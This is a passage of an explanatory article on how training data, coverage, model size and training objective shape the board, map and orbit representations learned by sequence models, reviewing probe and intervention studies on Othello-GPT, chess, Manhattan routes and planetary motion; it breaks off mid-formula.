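# How data, model size and training time shape the world representations that sequence models learn

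## What is an internal world representation, and how is its quality measured?

A sequence model is a neural network that takes a series of items, called tokens, and predicts the next one. Tokens can be words, musical notes or moves in a game. Large language models begin as sequence models trained on this task, called next-token prediction, across enormous quantities of text. The training data contains no separate description of the people, places or objects that the text is about. Yet the numbers that a trained network computes when making a prediction often contain usable information about them. A researcher can read from those numbers where the pieces stand on a game board, or roughly where a city lies. The world state is the set of facts that lie behind a sequence but don't appear in it. A world representation is the pattern in the network from which someone can read those facts.

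Some networks form an accurate world representation, while others form a patchy one or none. Training data, network size and training time could all affect this. Comparing their effects requires a trustworthy way to score the representation, but a single score is easy to misread.

### Othello-GPT

The standard example comes from *Emergent World Representations*, in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Four discs occupy the centre from the start, which leaves 60 playable squares.

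Each playable square is one token, so a game becomes a list of at most 60 squares. That list is the model's only input, and it leaves out the colour of each disc and which discs each move turned over. The main version of Othello-GPT trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and a second version trained on human tournament games.

The network turns each move into a vector of 512 numbers and passes the vectors through eight layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier moves and adds its result to the vectors, which are called activations. After the last layer, a final step converts the most recent move's vector into a probability for each square. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the move that came next slightly more probable. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Othello-GPT has 25.3 million weights. The weights stay fixed once training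 ends, while activations differ from game to game. Researchers can follow a representation as it develops by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

Each move in the training games is a random legal move, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Which moves are legal depends on the whole board, so a network that tracked the board would predict well. On unseen games, Othello-GPT's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this low error rate, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. Cao and colleagues used a stricter measure, the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves, and found that it climbs to 7.1% by move 58.

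### Reading the board with a probe

Good predictions do not establish that the network represents the board internally, so researchers test for this with a probe, a small separate model that predicts one chosen fact from the activations. They run many games through the trained Othello-GPT and store the 512 numbers at one layer after each move. A short program replays the same moves to compute the true board. The researchers then fit the probe, a classifier that predicts the state of each square from the stored vector *x*, without changing Othello-GPT's weights. Finally, they measure the share of squares it classifies correctly on vectors not used for fitting.

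For each square, a linear probe computes softmax(*Wx*), where *W* is a table of 512 × 3 weights and softmax turns the three resulting weighted sums, or scores, into probabilities for black, white and empty. A nonlinear probe first forms a set of weighted sums and replaces the negative ones with zero, then computes the three scores as weighted sums of the results. This lets it detect combinations, such as "one of these two features but not both", that no single weighted sum can capture.

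For a quantity such as latitude, the probe predicts a number and the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *y* is the true value, *ŷ* the prediction and *ȳ* the mean. If the squared errors add up to a quarter of the total variation, R² is 0.75.

In Othello-GPT, the linear probe got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, while the nonlinear probe's error fell as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

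### Why "mine, yours, empty" worked

That conclusion depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). On 1,000 held-out games, a linear probe with these labels reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer, compared with about 75% with the labels black, white and empty.

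A little algebra explains the jump. Suppose the activations contain, for one square, a number *m* that is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Let *c* be +1 when black is the current player and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then *m* × *c*. Since *c* changes sign with every turn, the same value of *m* means black on one move and white on the next. A linear probe fitted to all moves cannot multiply the two numbers, and half of its training data requires weights of the opposite sign to the other half. It can still learn whether a square is occupied, which accounts for much of its 75%. A nonlinear probe can approximate the product. The new labels record *m* instead of colour, so a linear probe can predict them without multiplying.

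A low linear probe score may only mean that the researcher chose an unhelpful description of the world. This matters when comparing models, because two networks could represent the board equally well but encode it differently.

### Changing the board inside the network

A high score shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it when choosing a move. To test whether it does, researchers use a causal intervention, in which they change the activations to represent a different world state and check whether the output changes to match.

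Li and colleagues took a partial game, picked a square, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a different state there. They repeated the edit at every layer from a middle one to the last, because later layers would otherwise use remaining information about the old board. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. The unreachable boards are the harder test because nothing like them occurs in the training games. Nanda and colleagues obtained a similar result, 0.10 errors, by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations.

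Even when an intervention succeeds, the network may also have other ways to reach its answer. In the second half of a game, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. Editing the network's board representation still changed its predictions in that half, so the network probably uses more than one mechanism at once.

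Edits can also affect things they weren't meant to change, so *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) calls for comparison with random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of control by switching off neurons that respond when a particular line of discs makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that line made the move legal, compared with 0.76% where a different line did. The damage was therefore specific, but in most cases the move kept much of its probability, which again points to other mechanisms.

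Failed interventions are harder to interpret. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and concluded that the boards their probes extracted had no causal role in most of the models. Their probes read the last layer, and Li and colleagues had found that editing only the deepest layers leaves the network too little computation to act on the edited board. The choice of layer may therefore partly explain the chess result.

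### Testing whole sequences

A third kind of evidence comes from what the model accepts or produces over many steps, rather than from its activations. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explained why checking one move at a time is too weak a test. In a game of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

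They proposed two tests. The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the model identifies which continuations are valid after only one of two sequences that lead to different states.

A model can do very well on the older tests and badly on these. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on shortest routes through Manhattan, written as turn-by-turn directions. Nearly 100% of its top predictions were legal turns, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection 91% of the time. But its compression score was 0.10 out of 1, and it found only 20% of the continuations that should have distinguished two states. Because of this weakness, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66% when the researchers replaced 1% of the model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

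Sequence tests have weak points too. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted only if the model gives each token a probability above a cut-off, 1% in their main results. A model trained on skilled play may give legal but bad moves a lower probability than that. Balogh and Jelasity avoid the cut-off by having an opponent play legal moves that try to provoke an illegal reply, but the results then depend heavily on the choice of opponent. One chess model, trained on 10 million random games, eventually made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the legal moves to which the model gave the highest probability. The figure was 67% against random legal moves and 97% against an opponent that sought out the model's errors. A failed sequence test also doesn't show whether the fault lies in the represented board or in the layers that turn a correct board into a move.

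### Controls for a fair comparison

Probe scores can differ between two datasets, model sizes or checkpoints even when the networks learned the same thing. The easiest safeguard is to compare scores with a majority-class baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. About half the squares on a typical Othello board are empty, so always answering "empty" is right 53% of the time.

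An untrained network is a stricter baseline, because its random weights still preserve some information about the moves. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe reached about 75% accuracy on an untrained network, while Nanda and colleagues report only 34% to 37% for a linear probe. Always answering "empty" would score higher than that linear probe, so 75% is the safer reference point.

The untrained-network control is essential when model size varies, because a linear probe can score higher on a wider network even without training. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a simulation with two hidden variables in which a linear probe on a random network approached an R² of 1 once the network was about 100 units wide. Larger models usually have wider activations, so each model size needs its own untrained network for comparison.

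*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how much of the answer can be recovered from the input alone. For Othello, its "floor" predicts the board from which player placed each disc, ignoring later flips. This scores 80%, higher than the linear black-white-empty probe. The paper then rescales each score as (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor), where the ceiling is the score the full input could support. By this measure, the "mine, yours, empty" probe recovers 92% of the available range. The same check applies to maps, where fragments of spelling in place names predict world coordinates with an R² of 0.61 without a language model.

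| Method | Squares correct | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Always "empty" | 53% | Li and colleagues |
| Commonest state for each square and move number | 62% | Nanda and colleagues |
| Untrained network, nonlinear probe | 75% | Li and colleagues |
| Disc placement without flips | 80% | Garg |
| Trained network, linear probe, black/white/empty | 75% | Nanda and colleagues |
| Trained network, nonlinear probe, black/white/empty | 98% | Li and colleagues |
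| Trained network, linear probe, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% | Nanda and colleagues |

These figures count single squares, and even a very accurate probe gets many more whole boards wrong than its per-square score suggests.

Probes used to compare networks also need equal amounts of training data, because a probe can learn the task by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) showed this by training probes to predict parts of speech, and then to predict labels assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, so its high accuracy was weak evidence about the language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. Training on fewer sentences made memorising harder and widened the gap between the two scores. If one network's probe trains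 on more examples than another's, some of its higher accuracy may come from the extra training rather than from the network's representation.

The test positions should be new as well. Li and colleagues divided individual positions at random between fitting and testing, so neighbouring positions from one game could end up in both sets. Nanda and colleagues held out entire games, but different move orders can still lead to the same board. The strictest test holds out world states, so that no state appears in both sets.

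### Five variables that tend to move together

With a sound measure in hand, an experimenter can vary five things:

- The amount of data is the number of training sequences.
- Coverage is how much of the space of possible world states those sequences visit. The Othello set without C5 openings had as many games as the original but lower coverage.
- Diversity is how much the examples differ in content, wording, task or rules.
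- Model size is the number of weights.
- Training time is the number of updates to those weights.

In practice, these factors rarely vary one at a time. New random games reach new positions, so more data usually means more coverage. A model that makes a fixed number of passes over its data also trains longer on a larger set. Balogh and Jelasity gave every chess model three passes, so their largest random dataset, with 20 times as many games as the smallest, also brought roughly 20 times as many updates. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of Othello variants, used 20 million games for models of one rule set and 40 million for models of two, so diversity and amount rose together. In the Manhattan experiments, Vafa and colleagues used 2.9 million, 31 million and 91 million sequences for the three kinds of route. The models they analysed had 89 million weights for the smallest set and 1.5 billion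 for the other two.

Careful design can separate some of these variables. For example, an experimenter can repeat a smaller dataset to keep the number of updates fixed. But the network then trains on each game more often, which makes the games easier to memorise, so even this comparison changes more than the amount of data.

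## Do models learn a better world representation from random data or from expert data?

Li and colleagues trained two versions of Othello-GPT with the same design on very different collections of games. The synthetic model learned from 20 million random games. The championship model learned from about 112,000 games played by humans. These were four-fifths of the 140,526 games collected from two websites, and the rest formed a test set.

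The model trained on random games (the synthetic model) did better on every measure than the one trained on championship games. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model. At each model's best layer, a nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of squares for the synthetic model and 9.4% for the championship model, or about one square per board compared with six. The probe error for an untrained network is about 25%, so the championship model did represent the board, but less accurately. The difference grew with depth. After the first layer, the probe errors were close, at 11.3% for the synthetic model and 12.8% for the championship model. The synthetic model's error then kept falling until the seventh layer, while the championship model's error reached its lowest point at the fourth layer and rose to 12.4% by the eighth.

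The two illegal-move rates come from different positions, because each model was tested on unseen games of the kind it was trained on. Most later studies share this weakness. Human games repeat many openings and popular replies, so a model trained and tested on them can often produce a legal move in these familiar positions without representing the whole board.

### Three explanations for the gap

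The simplest explanation is dataset size. The synthetic model saw nearly 180 times as many games.

Another reason is that random games cover much more of the space of possible boards. Skilled players avoid most legal moves, so their games cluster in a small part of that space. A network can predict moves in human games using shortcuts that work only on the boards humans reach.

The last explanation is that next-token prediction trains a network to match how often each move occurs in the data. Suppose a position has ten legal moves and experts always choose one of two, equally often. For random games, the ideal prediction gives 10% to each of the ten legal moves and zero to the other fifty squares, which identifies every legal move. For expert games, the ideal prediction gives 50% to each of the two good moves and zero to everything else. The eight poor but legal moves get the same probability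 as the fifty illegal ones, so the network can minimize its training loss without distinguishing them.

These explanations lead to different predictions, though more than one can be true. If size is the cause, the gap should disappear when both models are trained on the same number of games. If coverage is the cause, even a model trained on a huge number of human games should do poorly in positions that humans rarely reach. If the target is the cause, showing the network every legal move in the same human games should help it, but doing the same with random games should change little.

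### Forcing the models off their usual path

Vafa and colleagues had each of the two Othello models play whole games, choosing the moves for both sides. At each move, a random legal move had a fixed chance of replacing the model's choice. Without replacements, both models finished every game legally. With 10% of moves replaced, 97% of the synthetic model's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the championship model's. With half of the moves replaced, the figures were 99% and 1%.

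A fault much smaller than a total loss of the board would produce the collapse to 5%. A full game has about 60 moves, of which the model chooses about 54 at this replacement rate. If it breaks the rules on 5.17% of them, the rate that Li and colleagues measured on human games, it will finish only about 6% of its games. It is more surprising that the championship model made no mistakes when none of its moves were replaced. The moves it chooses probably lead to positions that it handles unusually well.

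The models differ just as sharply on the compression and distinction tests. On compression, the synthetic model scored 98% and the championship model scored 0%, the same as an untrained network. On distinction, the synthetic model found all of the continuations that should distinguish two boards, while the championship model found 27%.

The 0% result should be interpreted cautiously, because the 1% cut-off is especially strict for models of skilled play. For each pair of openings, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations from the model, and the pair failed if even one move fell below the cut-off after the other opening. The replacement test gives the same ranking without a cut-off, so it is stronger evidence. Neither test can distinguish between the explanations, however, because the models differ in dataset size, coverage and target all at once.

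### Shortest routes and random walks

In the Manhattan experiments, Vafa and colleagues generated shortest routes, random walks and a third kind of data between these extremes, "noisy" shortest routes. For the noisy routes, they altered the length of each street, as traffic might, before computing the best path. For the last column of the table, they replaced 10% of the model's choices with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

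| Training routes | Sequences | Current intersection read by probe | Compression score | Distinguishing continuations found | Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 91% | 0.10 | 20% | 6% |
| Noisy shortest | 31 million | 92% | 0.05 | 24% | 4% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 99% | 0.50 | 100% | 99–100% |

The amount of data differs between the rows, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the kind of route. It does provide some evidence against the size explanation. The model trained on noisy routes was far larger than the one trained on shortest routes and had more than ten times as many sequences, yet its scores were hardly different. The model trained on random walks was the same size as the noisy-route model and had only three times as much data, yet its scores were much higher. Noisy routes still head for the destination, while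 random walks include streets that no sensible driver would take, so the results fit the coverage explanation. They fit the target explanation equally well, since a legal turn that lengthens the trip is almost as rare in the shortest-route and noisy-route data as an impossible one.

The model trained on random walks did not learn a complete map either. It still failed to treat two routes to the same intersection as equivalent in half of the cases.

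### The problem of unequal numbers

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello. One was GPT-2, the design that most of these experiments use. They concluded that the models learn both to play the game and to represent the board, so the ability is not limited to one network design.

Testing the size explanation requires comparing models trained on equal numbers of human and random games. Even then, error rates measured on each model's own kind of game could be misleading. In a human game, a model can often make a legal move just by choosing a popular one. In random games, no legal move is more popular than another, so the model has only the position to rely on.

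An experiment with checkers used 22,607 human games and about 700 times as many synthetic ones (16 million). Because the datasets differ so much in size, a difference between a model trained on human games and one trained on synthetic games could not show which kind of play is the better source of training data.

### Sixteen million human games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, proposed that the championship Othello model did poorly because it had too few training games. If so, a model trained on a much larger collection of human games should do better. Othello has no such collection, but chess does, so Karvonen tested the idea on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times the size of the human Othello collection. The network received each game one character at a time and was never given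 the board position.

The larger of two models, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained copy of the model. The test is demanding because each square has 13 possible states in chess. Karvonen then edited the model's internal representation of the board. In 5,000 positions, he found a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%, but it sometimes also blurred the model's representation of where other pieces were.

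Human games can therefore produce an accurate board representation that the network uses. This partly supports the size explanation, but Karvonen trained no model on random games, so his result does not show which kind of data works better at 16 million games. The players were also far below championship standard, with an average rating of 1,690 on the Elo scale of playing strength, roughly the level of a club player. Their games contain many bad moves, which give a network some of the information about legality that expert games leave out.

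Human games also contain information that random games lack, such as how strong the players are. Karvonen trained a probe on a network's activations to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Training would encourage the network to estimate player strength because strength helps predict the next move.

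This estimate of skill complicates tests on unfamiliar positions. Against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, the 16-layer model won 69.6% of games from the normal starting position but only 16.7% after 20 random moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as games between weak players. When Karvonen added a "high skill" direction to the activations, the win rate after random openings rose to 43.2%. Much of the drop therefore came from the model predicting a weak player's moves when it could play better, not from poor coverage of such positions in the training data. Legality is a safer measure than winning here, because weak players also follow the rules.

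### Human, engine and random games in chess

Balogh and Jelasity made the widest comparison so far. They trained 24 chess models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives, all with the same 12-layer design. Three datasets contain random games. The others are 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games in which Stockfish played white against engines of varying strength, and the Lichess games that Karvonen had used.

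In the test, each model played black in 1,000 games that started with ten-move openings from its own training data. A game counted as a failure if the model made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. The strongest opponent tried each legal move and picked the one after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. With ordinary next-token training, this opponent caused a failure in 97% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games, and in about 39% against the model trained on Lichess games.

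The next table gives results for all six next-token models. Its error-seeking opponent is a variant that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies. The probe column leaves out empty squares that the probe also classifies as empty, because those are easy to get right.

| Training games | Illegal moves on unseen games of the same kind | Failures against random moves | Failures against error-seeking opponent | Squares read correctly, easy empty squares left out |
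|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 3.66% | 95% | 100% | 60% |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 3.60% | 82% | 100% | 75% |
| 2 million random | 0.86% | 85% | 99.9% | 79% |
| 10 million random | 0.14% | 67% | 99% | 88% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 0.23% | 15% | 64% | 89% |
| 16 million Lichess | 0.15% | 11% | 48% | 92% |

The random dataset and the Millionbase dataset of human games can be compared at 500,000 games each. The models trained on them made illegal moves at almost the same rate, and the error-seeking opponent beat both every time. The model trained on human games had a probe score 15 points higher, but some of that difference may come from game length. The probes get worse as a game goes on, and random games lasted 97 moves on average, compared with 75 for Millionbase games, counting both players' moves. At this dataset size, there is no sign that random games give the better model.

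Among the large datasets, human and engine games gave clearly better results than random games. The Stockfish model is the more useful comparison because it trained on fewer games than the largest random model and still failed less often against both opponents, so more data cannot explain its lead. The pattern also held when Balogh and Jelasity repeated the work with LLaMA, another network design. The error-seeking opponent succeeded in 98% of games against the LLaMA model trained on 10 million random games and in 66% against the one trained on Lichess games.

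### Where the chess numbers are not like for like

Three features of the test favour the models of skilled play.

Each model started from openings in its own training set, so the Lichess model began in positions from human games. It was also more likely to play sensible moves, which tended to keep it near those positions. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this is why it seemed reliable.

The Lichess model's games were also shorter. Against random moves, they lasted an average of 50 moves after the opening, compared with 107 for the model trained on 10 million random games. Presumably a model that imitates skilled players checkmates a random opponent quickly, which leaves it fewer moves in which to make a mistake. The Lichess model failed about a sixth as often per game as the random-game model, but about a third as often per move, with roughly 0.2 failures per 100 moves compared with 0.6.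 Many of the models also became unreliable in long games, after 150 moves, which was the length of the longest game in training.

False endings inflate the random model's failure rate too. Against the original error-seeking opponent, it wrongly declared the game over in 50% of games and made an illegal move in 45%. Its illegal-move rate is much closer to the Lichess model's total failure rate of 39%. The comparison is rough, because a game that stops at a false ending can't go on to include an illegal move.

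The order reverses with a gentle opponent, which plays the legal moves that the model rates most probable. The Lichess model then failed in 29% of games and the random one in 17%. Most of the Lichess failures were false endings. About 70% of its training games stop before the rules require it, usually because a player resigns, so the model had learned to predict early endings. The rules of chess do not determine when a player resigns, so these errors reveal little about how well the model represents the board.

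### Random openings for the Lichess model

To test the coverage explanation, Balogh and Jelasity started the Lichess model's games with random legal moves. Its failure rate against the original error-seeking opponent rose from about 39% to 67% after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. Against an opponent that played at random, the rate rose from 11% to 24%, 36% and 50% after the same numbers of moves. As the coverage explanation predicts, the model had not learned rules that work equally well on any board.

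Even so, the random-data model had higher failure rates than the Lichess model did after 60 random moves. Its standard openings were already random because it trained on random games, and its failure rates were 97% against the error-seeking opponent and 67% against random moves. These figures can't rank the two models precisely, because the openings differ in length and the Lichess model had more training games. They do show that poor coverage can damage a model of human play without making it worse than a model of random play.

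In Othello, Vafa and colleagues found the opposite when they replaced moves. This may be because the human data contained only 112,000 games for Othello but 16 million for chess. Chess is also harder to learn from random moves, since it has six kinds of piece and special rules for check, castling and promotion. Ten million random games may be too few. The random models improved steadily as their training data grew from 500,000 games to 10 million, and none was trained on more.

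### Changing the target while keeping the games

One of the four objectives tests the target explanation almost directly. Balogh and Jelasity trained the network to predict all the legal moves, each with equal probability, instead of the single move that came next in the game. The games, coverage and dataset size stayed the same.

On unseen games, the Lichess model's illegal move rate fell from 0.15% to 0.02%, and the Stockfish model's from 0.23% to 0.09%. The rate for the model trained on 10 million random games barely changed, from 0.14% to 0.15%. This fits the target explanation. In random games every legal move is already equally likely, so listing the legal moves adds little, while skilled games leave most of them out. But the benefit depended on having enough data. With 500,000 human games, the rate fell only from 3.60% to 3.29%.

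Balogh and Jelasity compared the moves each model gave at least 1% probability with the moves that were actually legal. Under next-token training, models trained on random games matched the legal set better than models trained on human or engine games. The new training target narrowed the difference.

In full games against an opponent that plays random moves, the same change raised the Lichess model's failure rate from 11% to 91%, mostly because the games became longer. A model with this target isn't trained to prefer good moves, so it no longer finishes its games quickly. They lasted 132 moves on average after the opening, and many ran past the 150-move limit, where the models break down. The failure rate per game is therefore a poor measure of how well the model knows the rules within that limit.

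The new target also barely changed how well a probe could read the board from each model. On the probe measure from the table above, the Lichess model went from 92% to 93% and the Stockfish model from 89% to 87%. Failure to separate bad moves from illegal ones seems to affect a network's outputs much more than what a probe can read from it.

### A readable board does not prevent illegal moves

Two further experiments show an even wider gap between representation and behaviour. In the first, Balogh and Jelasity trained the network and a linear board probe together, so that the network had to represent the board in a form the probe could read easily. The probe then identified essentially every square correctly, both in the model trained on 10 million random games and in the one trained on 16 million Lichess games. The error-seeking opponent's success rate changed little, going from 97.2% to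 97.6% against the random model and from about 39% to 35% against the Lichess model.

In their second experiment, Balogh and Jelasity tested whether board reading and move prediction depend on the same directions in the activations. For a given position, they calculated which small change to the activations would most affect the probe's error, and which would most affect the error in the predicted move. They compared the directions of these two changes using cosine distance, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Across all 24 models, the average distance was between 0.966 and 1.000, which means the two tasks used almost independent directions.

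Unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a value near 1 means only that the experiment found no link. The experiment also covered only the last layer. Karvonen's edits, which covered earlier layers, changed the moves of a model trained on the same Lichess data. Most likely, these chess models use a board representation, but the copy that a probe can read in the last layer has little effect on the choice of move.

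Balogh and Jelasity also built an opponent that tries to make the probe misread the board. When this opponent provoked an illegal move from the model trained on 10 million random games, the move was legal on the board that the probe read from the network in only 14% of cases. For the Lichess model, the figure was 19%. In the remaining cases, the move was illegal on the probe's board too.

### Which data are better?

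Dataset size probably accounts for part of the original Othello gap. In chess, training on 500,000 random games had no advantage over training on 500,000 human games, and training on millions of human games produced an accurate, usable board representation. Size does not explain why ten times as many near-shortest routes failed to improve the Manhattan model, or why 8 million engine games gave better results than 10 million random ones. The coverage explanation fits the Manhattan results and the Lichess model's trouble after random openings. The target explanation has the best-controlled evidence, since Balogh and Jelasity changed only the target, but that evidence concerns the model's moves more than its representation of the board.

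Random data have a clear advantage when sequences are easy to generate and the model must handle any legal position. When the number of games is limited, random play shows no advantage in the chess results, at least when each model starts from openings like those in its own training data. None of these studies trained models on large, equal numbers of human and random games, tested each model on both kinds, and probed the middle layers.

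*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) is a benchmark that uses 10 million real chess games and tests models on both unseen real games and random legal play. The models predict the board instead of the next move. If a model does worse on the random games, its errors cannot come from confusing bad moves with illegal ones, so the more likely cause is the training data's coverage.

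## How much data does an accurate internal map need?

Balogh and Jelasity found that probes read the chessboard more accurately when the model was trained on more random games, but they tested only three dataset sizes, too few to show how much data is enough or what that amount depends on. Researchers began to study this question in 2021 with small collections of chess games. The most precise answer so far comes from models of planetary motion. A network trained on 20 billion tokens predicted orbits almost perfectly but still had a poor internal map of space.

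### Early chess experiments

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained the same 12-layer transformer on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 human games. They wrote each move as two tokens, the square a piece leaves and the square where it lands. This notation lets researchers check the model's knowledge of the board without a separate probe. If they give the model the moves so far plus "f1", it predicts where the piece on f1 will land. If that piece is a bishop and the model predicts g1, which no bishop can reach from f1, the model has probably misidentified the piece.

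To test more directly whether the model tracked piece locations, the team inserted a letter for the piece type before a random share of the training moves. They could then end a list of moves with "N", for knight, and check whether the model's next token was the square of a knight that could move.

The table gives results on 1,000 positions, each 51 to 100 moves into an unseen game. Only the models in the "piece found" column were trained with the extra letters.

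| Training games | Piece found | Legal destination for the piece that moved in the real game | Legal destination for another movable piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 91.3% | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 98.2% | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 100.0% | 97.7% | 91.9% |

The largest set had 13 times as many games as the smallest, and the rate of illegal destinations for the piece that actually moved fell 11-fold, from 26.0% to 2.3%. For other pieces, the rate fell only about fourfold. Those pieces often had legal moves but no good ones, and human games contain few pointless moves.

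The extra letters could partly replace data. With 15,000 training games, adding them to a quarter of the moves raised the share of legal destinations from 74.0% to 88.4%, even though the test games contained no letters. With 200,000 games they made almost no difference.

Training time complicates the comparison because each model made up to ten passes over its games, which allowed about 2,500 updates for the smallest set and 33,000 for the largest. Stöckl (2021), in *Watching a Language Model Learning Chess*, reduced this problem by comparing models after equal training time. He trained them on sets of 99,604, 577,202 and 2,163,417 games from Lichess. He then had each model continue games from a given position and counted the legal moves before its first illegal one.

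The models trained on the fewest games did worst from familiar openings. Each increase in training data led to longer runs of legal moves from positions ten moves into unseen human games. The same was true after ten random moves, although the models then made only a few legal moves on average. The usual language-model measures did not show this pattern. The models with the smallest dataset improved fastest in next-move accuracy and in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts each token. This was probably because they saw the same games repeatedly and memorised them.

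### Good orbits, wrong forces

A chessboard has 64 squares, and even in 15,000 games, pieces land on each square thousands of times. Positions in space are continuous, so a researcher who wants to turn them into tokens has to choose how finely to divide space.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions at regular intervals and divided each of the two axes into 7,000 bins, with one token per bin. Each axis was 100 astronomical units (AU) long, where one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so each bin was 0.014 AU wide. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, for 25 passes over the resulting 20 billion tokens.

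The model predicted planet positions in unseen systems with an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that always predicts no movement.

Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, so he could predict a planet's path by continuing the curve. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force of strength *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. This law can also predict orbits, and it applies to problems that don't involve ellipses. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law.

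They tested this by fine-tuning the network, which means continuing its training on a small new dataset, rather than reading its activations. A network that already computes something like forces should need few examples to learn to output them. The team supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's planets, and the network predicted the remaining forces badly. A simple nearest-neighbour method did well with the same number of examples when it was given the true masses, relative positions and velocities.

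In a larger test, the network learned to predict the strength of the force across thousands of systems. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that matches the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). The same search recovered Newton's formula every time from the predictions of the nearest-neighbour method.

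A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so one could object that no network could work it out from positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two known force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, leaving only distance to vary within a system. They also trained another model on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses. That model did no better, and the search returned *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*^*r*.

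### A disordered table of coordinates

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for a more basic fault in the same network. Force depends on distance, and distance depends on coordinates, so they checked whether the network had learned the order of its 7,000 coordinate bins. A transformer looks up each token in a table of embeddings, which here are lists of 768 numbers. The embeddings start out random, so the one for bin 3,000 is initially no more similar to the one for bin 3,001 than to the one for bin 6,000, and the network has to learn any order from the data.

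Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe that predicts each bin's coordinate from its embedding. With the published model weights, R² was about 0.86 for both axes. A probe with 768 weights would score roughly 0.11 on 7,000 random embeddings, so training created most of this structure.

An R² of 0.86, calculated with equal weight on all bins across 100 AU, still corresponds to a typical error of about 11 AU, which is more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. When the researchers passed a circular orbit through the probe, the output was four blurry clusters, one for each quarter of the circle. The embeddings preserved the rough layout of space but lost most of the local detail.

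As with the early linear probes of Othello-GPT, the low score may only mean that the network stores the coordinates in a nonlinear form. The network must recover precise positions somewhere, or it could not predict orbits so well. Liu and colleagues accept that a nonlinear map is possible, but found that other training settings produce an accurate linear one.

### A formula for data and bins

To find those settings, they replaced the planets with a point that swings back and forth along a line:

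*x*(*t*) = *A* sin(*ωt* + *φ*)

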